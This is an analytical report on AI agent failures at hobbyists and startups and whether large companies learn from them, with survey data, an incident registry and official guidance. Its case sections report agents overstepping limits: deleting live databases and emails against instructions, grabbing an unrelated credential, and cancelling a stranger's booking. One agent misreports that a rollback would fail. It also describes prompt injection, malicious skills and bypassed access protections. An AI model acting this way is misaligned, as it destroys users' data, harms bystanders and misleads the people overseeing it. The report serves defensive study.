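# Do early AI agent failures at hobbyists and startups make large companies more careful?

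## Who uses AI agents first, and what others could learn from their failures

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending email. The first agent failures to reach the news came mostly from hobbyists, founders and small startups. Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database in 2025. In early 2026, researchers found a series of security holes in OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. Established companies could read about these failures without suffering them. Commentators disagree about whether the companies learned anything, and about whether any caution that followed will reduce the harm agents do or only delay it.

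### Why access decides the damage

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, defines an agent more strictly as a program that is controlled by a large language model, keeps its state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. This excludes ordinary chatbots, which have no tools to call, and ordinary automation scripts, which have no language model. The freedom to act ranges from a person ordering every action to nobody overseeing the agent at all.

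Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete some old customer records, and the agent deletes the whole customer table instead. If the agent is working in a test copy, the developer can restore the data in ten minutes. If the same agent makes the same mistake in the production system, which customers use, it takes the business offline. If the only backup is on a server the agent can also reach, the records may be gone for good.

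A more reliable model reduces the expected loss from wrong deletions, but moving the agent out of production reduces it far more. Suppose the agent makes a wrong deletion once in a thousand tasks, and each mistake costs £20 in the test copy and £200,000 in production. The expected loss is then 2p per task in the test copy and £200 per task in production. A model ten times as reliable would cut the production loss to £20 per task, which is still a thousand times the original model's loss in the test copy.

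One common safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, so that a wrong command can do less damage. Another is human approval, which requires a person to confirm an agent's action before it takes effect. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reads what they are approving. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, the UK's AI Security Institute named human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in a test case it examined.

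An agent's access also determines what an attacker can gain. Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or file that an agent reads and obeys as if its user had written it. Li and colleagues describe the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. An email assistant that can read the whole inbox, receive messages from anyone and send replies has all three, so a stranger's message can make it forward the user's files. If the assistant couldn't send anything, it might still try to follow the message's instructions, but it couldn't pass the files on.

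In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's action, or an attack on an agent, caused real harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm, but luck or recovery prevented it. For example, an agent deletes a production table, but a colleague happens to have copied it the night before.

### Tail deployers and mainstream enterprises

A tail deployer is a hobbyist, founder or small startup that gives an agent far more access and freedom than most organisations would. "Tail" refers to the thin end of a statistical distribution. A mainstream enterprise is a typical established company with security staff, change procedures and legal exposure. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* shows the difference: 68% of large businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 29% of micro businesses. It also found that 83% of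 large businesses had an incident response plan or most of the parts of one, compared with 32% of businesses of all sizes. The large-business figures are based on only 155 firms, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

Hobbyists and startups adopt agents earlier partly because they don't need anyone's approval. A person working alone can install an agent and give it all their passwords in one evening. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey by the UK's technology ministry with 100 follow-up interviews, found that micro and small firms commonly decided about AI by trial and error, while mid-sized and large ones wanted a formal analysis of the return on investment.

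They also have less to lose, at least in absolute terms. A hobbyist who wrecks a side project answers to no regulator and breaks no contract. A founder may lose the whole business, but the business is small. They are also curious. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quotes the security firm Snyk on OpenClaw enthusiasts who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. Li and colleagues report that 60,000 people starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days of its going viral, and that by April 2026 it had more than three million monthly users but no customers in the Fortune 500.

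A small company is not necessarily a tail deployer. Jason Grad, who runs a 20-person startup, told staff to keep OpenClaw off all company hardware, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Someone who works at a large company can still be a tail deployer. Krebs on Security reports that OpenClaw began mass-deleting the messages of Summer Yue, a director of safety at Meta. Employees can bring a tail deployer's habits into a mainstream enterprise through shadow use, which means using an AI tool for work without their employer's knowledge or permission.

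Hobbyists and startups were the first to give agents wide access with few checks, but large companies are now ahead in formal deployment, as the next figures show.

### How many companies run agents, and how many have rules for them

Official statistics mostly count AI of every kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% of American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that such figures count a business if it used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. About 117,000 businesses answered their more detailed supplement, a response rate of around 10%. Their estimate of the share using AI rises from 18% to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. A company that knowingly runs agents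 should answer yes to the general question about AI, so these figures are a rough upper limit on agent use.

Official surveys in the UK and Canada don't count AI agents separately. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used some AI technology, but its list of technologies has no entry for agents. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses used AI, and 28.2% of those used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5% of all Canadian businesses, and an unknown share of them have only a chatbot on their website.

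DSIT asked firms about "agentic AI" by name and counted pilots as use. Of the 16% of firms that used AI, 7% said they used agentic AI, or roughly one British firm in a hundred. But the interviews took place between February and May 2025, a long time ago in this field, and very few of the people interviewed at length could define the term.

The most useful recent survey of agents is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), though the consultancy advises companies on AI and so has an interest in the subject. In May and June, McKinsey asked 1,719 people about systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed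 at 22%. No more than 12% of organisations were scaling agents in any single function. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had put agent deployment in 2025 below 10% in nearly all functions.

Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* gives a higher figure, 57%, for deploying agents for "multi-stage workflows", based on a late-2025 survey of over 500 technical leaders in the United States. Anthropic sells the models that such agents run on. Luz, in *What the OpenClaw vulnerability reveals about the future of agentic AI security*, cites a PwC figure of 79% for organisations that have deployed agents "at some level", which could include anything from a small trial to widespread use.

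The ONS has a sensible explanation for gaps of this size, such as the one between its own figure of 35% for British firms and another survey's 71%. It says that senior executives asked whether their company uses any AI anywhere will say yes more often than surveys of direct use suggest, and that samples of larger firms raise the figure further. One can fairly say only that about two in five very large companies have taken agents past the pilot stage somewhere, and that agent users are a minority of all businesses, probably well under a fifth in the United States. Unapproved use by employees would add to these figures. The ONS found that 55% of employed people use AI for work or education, far above the share of firms, and DSIT warned that its interviews with the person in charge of technology could not capture unapproved use.

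Fewer companies have rules for AI than use it. In the UK government's survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to. These are the best official figures, but they cover AI in general. Luz, who works for a security company, quotes Deloitte's finding that 21% of companies have a "mature" governance model for agents. Respondents judged for themselves whether their model was mature.

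Large firms do not seem much happier with their own AI controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on research firm Vanson Bourne's survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million. The article names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on the results. More than half of the respondents said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The question covered five categories of AI, including chatbots and older automation, so the result does not describe agents alone. Of those whose companies had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

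### Does the lesson transfer?

Vicarious learning means changing one's own practice because of what happened to someone else. For a tail deployer's failure to make a mainstream enterprise safer, four things have to happen:

1. The company hears of the failure.
2. It judges that the same could happen there.
3. It changes a practice.
4. It keeps the change.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If a company had a 70% chance of getting through each of the four steps, it would have a 24% chance of getting through them all (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is made up, but multiplying the chances shows how a famous failure can still change little.

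Ordinary cyber security gives some idea of where lessons get lost. News of attacks seems to reach organisations easily, since those of every size brought up recent large attacks unprompted when the UK government's researchers interviewed them. One large firm said its board now wanted to take less risk, while a respondent at a small firm thought the leadership merely wanted to tell clients they were secure. Among businesses that had come across government security guidance, 38% changed something after seeing it and 46% did nothing. Guidance is not the same as news of a disaster, but the news does not seem to have increased training either. The share of businesses running security training or awareness sessions was 19%, the same as the year before.

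Firms may find it even harder to maintain a change than to make one. The share of small businesses that assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44%, which erased the previous year's gains. These are annual snapshots, so they cannot prove that individual firms dropped measures they had adopted, but it seems unlikely that the totals would fall so far if none had.

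A large company may be cautious about AI agents without having learned from anyone else's failures. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) records that Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw, which looks like a response to its known weaknesses. But Li and colleagues attribute the lack of Fortune 500 customers to what enterprises require of any software: control over who may do what, audit trails, support contracts and regulatory compliance. A company with those requirements would have rejected OpenClaw even if nothing had ever gone wrong with it. Showing that a company learned from an early failure requires evidence of a practice that changed after the failure and would not have changed without it.

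Some hold that large companies can learn from early failures without suffering much harm themselves, and that those with security staff and lawyers are well placed to do so. Others hold that companies blame the failures on amateurs and think they don't apply to them. It is also possible that most companies learn little directly, but become safer because their suppliers, standards bodies and insurers learn from the failures.

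### If companies become cautious, is there less harm or only later harm?

Suppose a company learns from others' early failures and keeps agents out of its production systems for one more year. Without the delay, the agents would have made ten serious errors in their first year. If neither the agents nor the safeguards improve while the company waits, it will have those ten errors a year later. If suppliers halve the error rate in the meantime, it will have five.

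A company that waits a year to use agents will nearly always have had fewer failures by any given date, because it has used them for a year less. It has also had a year less of their benefits. Waiting reduces failures per task only if the models, the default settings or the company's own controls improve during that year.

Optimists expect large companies to learn from the early failures of hobbyists and startups, and conclude that delaying adoption prevents harm. Sceptics reply that companies will meet the same failures later, when they run more agents and those agents can reach more systems. A more pessimistic view is that official caution drives employees to use agents without approval, so the harm happens just as soon, and in places where nobody is looking for it.

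## What went wrong at hobbyists and startups

Most arguments about early agent failures draw on the same few cases. In several of them, the person who ran the agent was the first to report what happened, which means many of the details come from someone with a stake in how the story sounds.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app on Replit. Replit's users describe a program, and an agent writes and runs it. The agent could change the code and run commands on the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes, and had repeated the instruction several times, but the agent deleted the database during the freeze. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), it issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one.

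When Lemkin tried to recover the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and nothing in the database blocked commands while it lasted. The agent also had no separate test copy of the database to work in, though Replit added one afterwards.

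### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw caused trouble in several ways within about a month. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, called it a hobby project and warned that most non-technical people should not install it, but many did. By default, the program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, which is safe but prevents the owner from reaching it from other devices.

*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz, describes how people got round OpenClaw's protections. Some rented a cheap server and set OpenClaw to accept connections from any address. They then got an error message because the browser would not identify the device over an unencrypted link, and the message named the setting that would switch the protection off. Other users put a second program, called a reverse proxy, in front of OpenClaw. This made visitors from the internet look like someone sitting at the machine,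 so OpenClaw might not ask them to log in. Where a login was still required, OpenClaw accepted a one-letter password.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 installations on the open internet on 31 January 2026, though most required an access token. Cruz, who works for the security-ratings firm Bitsight, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, but that includes some that disappeared after a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and considered 63% of them vulnerable. Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard all sell this kind of monitoring.

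Strangers may be able to reach an installation without having broken into it. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw. Attackers were certainly looking for targets, though. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy installation who saw the first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the program around it.

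The second problem was malicious add-ons. OpenClaw users can give the agent new abilities by installing "skills" from a public marketplace called ClawHub. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the security firm Koi found skills there that spread keyloggers, backdoors and a data-stealing program for Macs. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nothing separates a skill from the agent, so whoever wrote the skill can do everything the agent can, including use accounts it has already logged in to. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security firm, that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, though nobody seems to have counted the victims.

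Moltbook is a social network on which OpenClaw agents post messages to one another. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Sending this key to browsers is normal with the database service Moltbook used, provided the site's owner turns on a setting that limits which records each visitor can see, but on Moltbook that setting was off.

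Anyone with the key could therefore read and change the whole database. It held 1.5 million tokens that could be used to take over agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained users' keys to OpenAI's services. According to the database, only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the last hole was closed a little over three hours later. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit posts. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have used the posts for prompt injection. Wiz describes no theft by criminals, so as far as anyone knows, this was a near miss.

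The OpenClaw case in which the agent itself went wrong involved the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's safety director. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her account. After trying the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox, Yue gave it her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can work with at one time. OpenClaw condensed the earlier part of the session to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

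The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it and kill the program there. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it "tried to delete" them. The only safeguard against deletion was a sentence in the agent's working text, and the agent's software could remove that sentence without notifying anyone.

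### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote a long public post about it about 30 hours later. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system.

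The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could do more. But Railway's tokens at the time allowed any operation, including deleting live data. The agent sent one command, Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

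Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. The data turned out to be recoverable, as The Verge noted in a brief, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

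Crane printed the agent's explanation at length. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. The Verge's brief rightly advises some scepticism. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible account that may not match what happened, so the sequence of commands is better evidence.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. Crane says the agent was in a test environment. The two accounts can be reconciled. PocketOS had a test copy, but a key to the live system was in a file the agent could read, so the separation gave very little protection.

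### The gym booking, August 2026

The last case happened in April and became news in August. Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent it instructions over WhatsApp. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, he already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. He asked it to get him into a popular pilates class. The agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and did so.

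Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that he was now third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's software checked who was asking when someone made a booking or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled, so the agent could remove a stranger but couldn't put them back. At Bird's request, the agent drafted an email reporting the flaw to the software's supplier, and he approved it.

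Commentators disagree about whose fault this was. The security researcher Florian Roth, cited by The Next Web, argues that Bird asked for something the booking system had no legitimate way to provide. But Australia's ABC, which broke the story, reported that the agent had cancelled the stranger's place before Bird asked to move up. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, treated it as a case of an agent reaching its goal in a way the user had not intended. ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what they do. It also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find such flaws quickly.

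Bird's story has little independent confirmation. He has deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC, and Men's Fitness notes that the ABC named neither the gym nor the software provider. A later experiment at least makes the story believable. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the security firm Aikido built a mock booking site with the same two flaws and ran the same model on it ten times. The agent got past the booking limit in nine runs, and in two of those it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking.

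Bird lost nothing, but the person who did had never installed an agent, and apparently nobody told them why they had dropped off the list. In the other cases, the person who took the risk bore at least part of the loss, which gave them a reason to change their habits. Bird called the episode a warning to use the agent responsibly, but also said it was "not the end of the world".

### Which causes belong to amateurs

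Some of these failures would be unusual at a company with a competent IT department. Such a company would normally have a test database separate from the live one, but Lemkin's project didn't. The company would keep at least one backup that a single command couldn't reach, but PocketOS's only such backup was three months old. It would not knowingly put a powerful program's control panel on the open internet behind a one-letter password, and somebody would probably have reviewed database settings like Moltbook's before launch.

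Hobbyist and corporate use of OpenClaw are hard to separate. Cruz traced the exposed installations to the organisations whose networks they were on. Most belonged to the technology sector, which includes the hosting companies that rent servers to hobbyists, but some were in finance, healthcare, insurance and government. Cruz takes this as a sign that OpenClaw may already be running inside corporate networks, though it isn't possible to tell from the data whether the IT departments knew.

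Crane's token had power over his whole account because Railway offered no narrower kind, so every Railway customer, large or small, had the same problem. Large companies can afford people to look after credentials, but they also have far more credentials, spread over far more files. An agent that searches for a working key when its own fails is therefore more likely to find one at a large company.

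Prompt injection and malicious add-ons are also risks for everybody. A large company can restrict which add-ons its staff install, but it still has to read its customers' emails, which can contain prompt injections.

The most common cause is relying on written instructions, rather than technical restrictions, to limit what an agent does. Lemkin's freeze, Yue's request to wait and Crane's project rules were all written instructions, and the agents were technically able to ignore them. Crane cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits. Professional staff may write better instructions, but an agent can still ignore them. A database account without permission to delete would have protected Lemkin however the agent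 interpreted his messages.

Agents also did things outside their assigned tasks. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, and Bird had not asked for anyone to be removed. This tendency comes from the model and the software around it, so a large company that buys the same product gets it too. Aikido's experiment supports this, since it reproduced the behaviour with no amateur involved.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) offers a broader check on this sorting. Akhond and colleagues collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports from OpenClaw's own issue tracker that described concrete security concerns, and matched them to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found 521 matches across 59 types, mostly failures of access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution of code. The catalogue covers all kinds of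 software, and professional developers have struggled with these weaknesses for decades. However, all the reports concern OpenClaw, and the researchers did not test whether each weakness was exploitable, so we can't tell from the study how common the same faults are in a large company's agents.

For deletions, at least, the shared causes explain why the agent deleted anything, while the amateur causes mostly explain why the loss was so large. A bank's engineer who reads about PocketOS may be right that the bank has proper backups, but the bank may still have a token with too many permissions in a file somewhere. Backups also help only with deletion. They can't undo an email that an agent has sent or a password it has leaked, and they would not have restored the place that the stranger at the gym lost.

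### The Agent Incident Registry

We can't tell from a few famous cases how typical they are. The Agent Incident Registry is the most careful attempt to collect the rest. Kumar and colleagues closed it for analysis on 5 September 2026, with 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates, 115 of them duplicates. Each event needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation to support it, and they excluded another 52 leads that lacked this support.

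One person assigned each label or made the final decision on it, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second person could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people working separately would have agreed. The authors declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

Their coding separates how an event came to light from whether anyone suffered real harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstration, because no customer is known to have lost anything, and record the Replit deletion as real harm.

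| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the supplier or published by it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 failures with no attacker, only 38 resemble Replit and PocketOS in that a generative AI agent took the action. In 44 of the others, the system was a machine acting in the physical world with no generative AI, and in the remaining 10 the agent did not itself take the harmful action. Of the 38 comparable cases, 34 caused real harm. These cases are enough to show that such failures happen beyond a few famous ones.

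These failures also expose a gap in how people test agents. Kumar and colleagues found that every case in InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases, begins with text planted by an attacker. An agent could therefore pass them all and still do what Cursor's agent did at PocketOS.

Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates. That would require a total, such as the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they carried out, and nobody has that number. The 34 failures could have come from a million tasks or from ten billion.

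The share of records with real harm does not measure risk either, because it depends on whose reports are in the collection. Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved real harm. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm, and without them the share is 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40%.

Human approval may well reduce harm, but the registry can't show whether it does. Among the same 336 records, real harm appears in 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's important actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. A company could easily misuse this gap as evidence for human approval, because only 25 records involve approval, and 23 of them are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures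 for the whole registry as if each group had the same mix of sources. The shares were then 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy, but there are too few records to support a conclusion either way.

The registry is weakest on the information most needed to tell causes apart. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked or failed, and the field for how much access the agent's tools had is "unknown" in every record.

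### Whose failures become public

Of the 92 failures without an attacker, only five did no harm. People probably rarely report harmless failures, so the true share is likely higher. An agent that tries to delete a database but lacks permission doesn't make the news, and Kumar and colleagues observe that working safeguards seldom appear in public reports.

Company size may similarly affect which failures become public. As an invented example, suppose small firms and large firms each have a total of 100 agent failures in a year, but small firms publish 30 of theirs and large firms publish three. The public record would then contain 33 failures, 91% of them from small firms, even though small firms had only half of all failures. Someone who sees mostly founders and hobbyists in the news can't tell from the coverage whether large firms have fewer failures or publish fewer of them.

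Founders have good reasons to publicize these failures. Crane wanted his data back, and within ten minutes of discovering the deletion he tagged Railway's chief executive on X. His post ended with an appeal to reporters. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the account drew 4.5 million views, and that the chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of engaging with the thread. A large customer would more likely have had a support contract and someone to call. It would also have had lawyers and a communications department with reasons to keep the matter quiet.

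The law requires companies to disclose some failures, but mainly those in which personal data leaks or investors could lose a significant amount of money. If an agent at an insurance company deletes an internal table and an engineer restores it by the evening, the company usually doesn't have to tell the public. Kumar and colleagues point to a similar bias in a public database of data breaches, whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains.

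These cases offer a little evidence that failures can go unreported. The gym's software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Bird's story went largely unnoticed for four months until journalists picked it up, and he then withdrew his account. Cruz's scan found OpenClaw on the networks of financial, healthcare and government organisations, yet the well-known OpenClaw stories are about individuals and a startup. Those organisations may have had no failures, or their failures may not have been made public.

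Some agent failures at large companies do become public. The BBC report notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their agents attacked outside companies' systems during tests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) compares the gym story with these disclosures and finds the disclosures far more ominous. Failures inside Amazon and Meta have also become public. But companies that build AI models have more to gain by publishing than a retailer or a bank does, because they study agent failures as part of their business and because the outsiders affected by these tests might have spoken up first.

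Nobody can measure this bias from public records, because the missing failures are in companies' internal logs. Kumar and colleagues don't break their records down by size of organisation, and such a breakdown would have the same bias. The record probably makes agent failures look more confined to amateurs than they are, though nobody knows by how much. Security managers help decide which failures become public, so a manager who concludes from the news that only hobbyists have these failures is relying on a biased sample.

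## The view that early failures make companies careful

Optimists argue that early failures do limited damage and warn others. If a hobbyist's agent deletes an inbox, only the hobbyist loses data, and everyone who reads about it learns that the same could happen to them. A large company that had to discover this risk on its own might do so by losing its customers' records.

Suppose an agent failure costs a founder £10,000, and 100 banks are on course to make the same mistake at a cost of £2 million each. If one bank in ten reads about the founder and adds a safeguard that works, the banks save £20 million in total. These figures are invented, but they show that the optimists can be right even if most companies pay no attention, as long as some of those that do would otherwise have failed. If the only banks that react already had good backups, the founder's failure prevents almost no losses.

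Hobbyists also find failures that a company's own tests would probably miss. A corporate pilot covers tasks that somebody thought of beforehand. Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw has no rules and that this is part of its appeal. Its users therefore try almost anything. Summer Yue's inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction not to delete it, a case that few test plans would have included.

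OpenClaw is open source, so outsiders can also inspect its code. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, reports that a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in the software by late April 2026, over 100 of them rated high in severity. A company considering OpenClaw could look these up instead of discovering them itself.

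Large companies are also better able to act on what they read. McKerchar writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block OpenClaw or confine it to a safe setup. McKerchar is head of security at Sophos, which sells such controls. News of a failure also helps people inside a company who already wanted tighter limits. A security manager who asked in 2025 for agents to have their own restricted accounts may have been told that the risk was theoretical, an answer that was harder to give by February 2026.

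### Bans and isolated trials

Companies reacted quickly to OpenClaw. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious OpenClaw skills on 1 February 2026. By 8 February, the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw at work, according to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026). Kakao's rule covered its internal network and work devices, and the company said it was protecting its information assets. This was the first time Korean companies had formally announced a ban on a particular AI tool since worries about the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Wired reported similar rules at Meta and at Jason Grad's startup.

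CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* told staff not to install OpenClaw on any work machine, connect a personal device running it to the company's Wi-Fi, or give it access to any company data, including meeting notes and screenshots. Anyone who had already used it, "even briefly", had to disconnect it and tell the security team, which would check their devices and replace their access keys.

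In China, the pressure came from the state. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, cites anonymous sources who said that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, but some notices allowed it with prior approval. Meanwhile, Tencent and Alibaba were offering their own easy-to-install versions, and several local governments were promising subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw.

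Others advised isolating OpenClaw instead of banning it. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), published on 19 February, advised against running it on ordinary work computers and suggested that most organisations might do best not to use it. For those that still wanted to evaluate it, the paper recommended using a separate physical or virtual machine, dedicated accounts and data that wasn't sensitive, monitoring it continuously, and expecting to wipe and rebuild the machine regularly. Microsoft recommended its own security products for much of this work.

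IMDA published more detailed conditions in May, drawing on the experience of Microsoft, Tencent, the ride-hailing company Grab and Singapore's own government agencies. Several of these conditions would have limited failures that hobbyists and startups had already suffered:

| IMDA's condition for using OpenClaw | Earlier failure |
|---|---|
| A separate device with no sensitive data on it | Malicious skills stole data from users' computers |
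| No real access keys within the agent's reach; a separate service adds them to each request | PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file |
| Approval that the system enforces, because an agent may "forget" a written instruction | Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait |
| Tests that attempt forbidden actions, to check that the restrictions hold | PocketOS's agent could delete live data from a test environment |

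The third condition is especially close to Yue's case. IMDA suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for a person before it deletes anything. But the malicious skills are the only failures in the table that IMDA mentions. Careful engineers could have worked out the other conditions from general principles, without having heard of Yue or PocketOS.

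Bans seem to have lasted. In late September, Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on OpenClaw's own blog, that most IT departments still ban agents of this kind by default. Lin was announcing a version meant to overcome that reluctance and relied on feedback from organisations, not a survey. A month earlier, OpenClaw's developers had added stronger isolation, role-based permissions and approval controls (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*). Companies that had banned OpenClaw for lacking these features then had a reason to reconsider. Lin's remark suggests that few had done so, perhaps because public interest had fallen far since its peak in March.

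Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open-source AI OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw users can connect it to Kakao's calendar, maps and other services through a developer platform. The integration made OpenClaw more useful to Kakao's customers but didn't lift the restriction on Kakao's own staff.

### The joint guidance of six cyber agencies

The most prominent official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which appeared on 1 May 2026. Two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote it jointly with the Australians. They divide the risks of agents into five kinds:

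- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, a company lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. For instance, software that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up may let it go on using a permission that is out of date.
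- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts.
- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer, and the next may accept it as fact.
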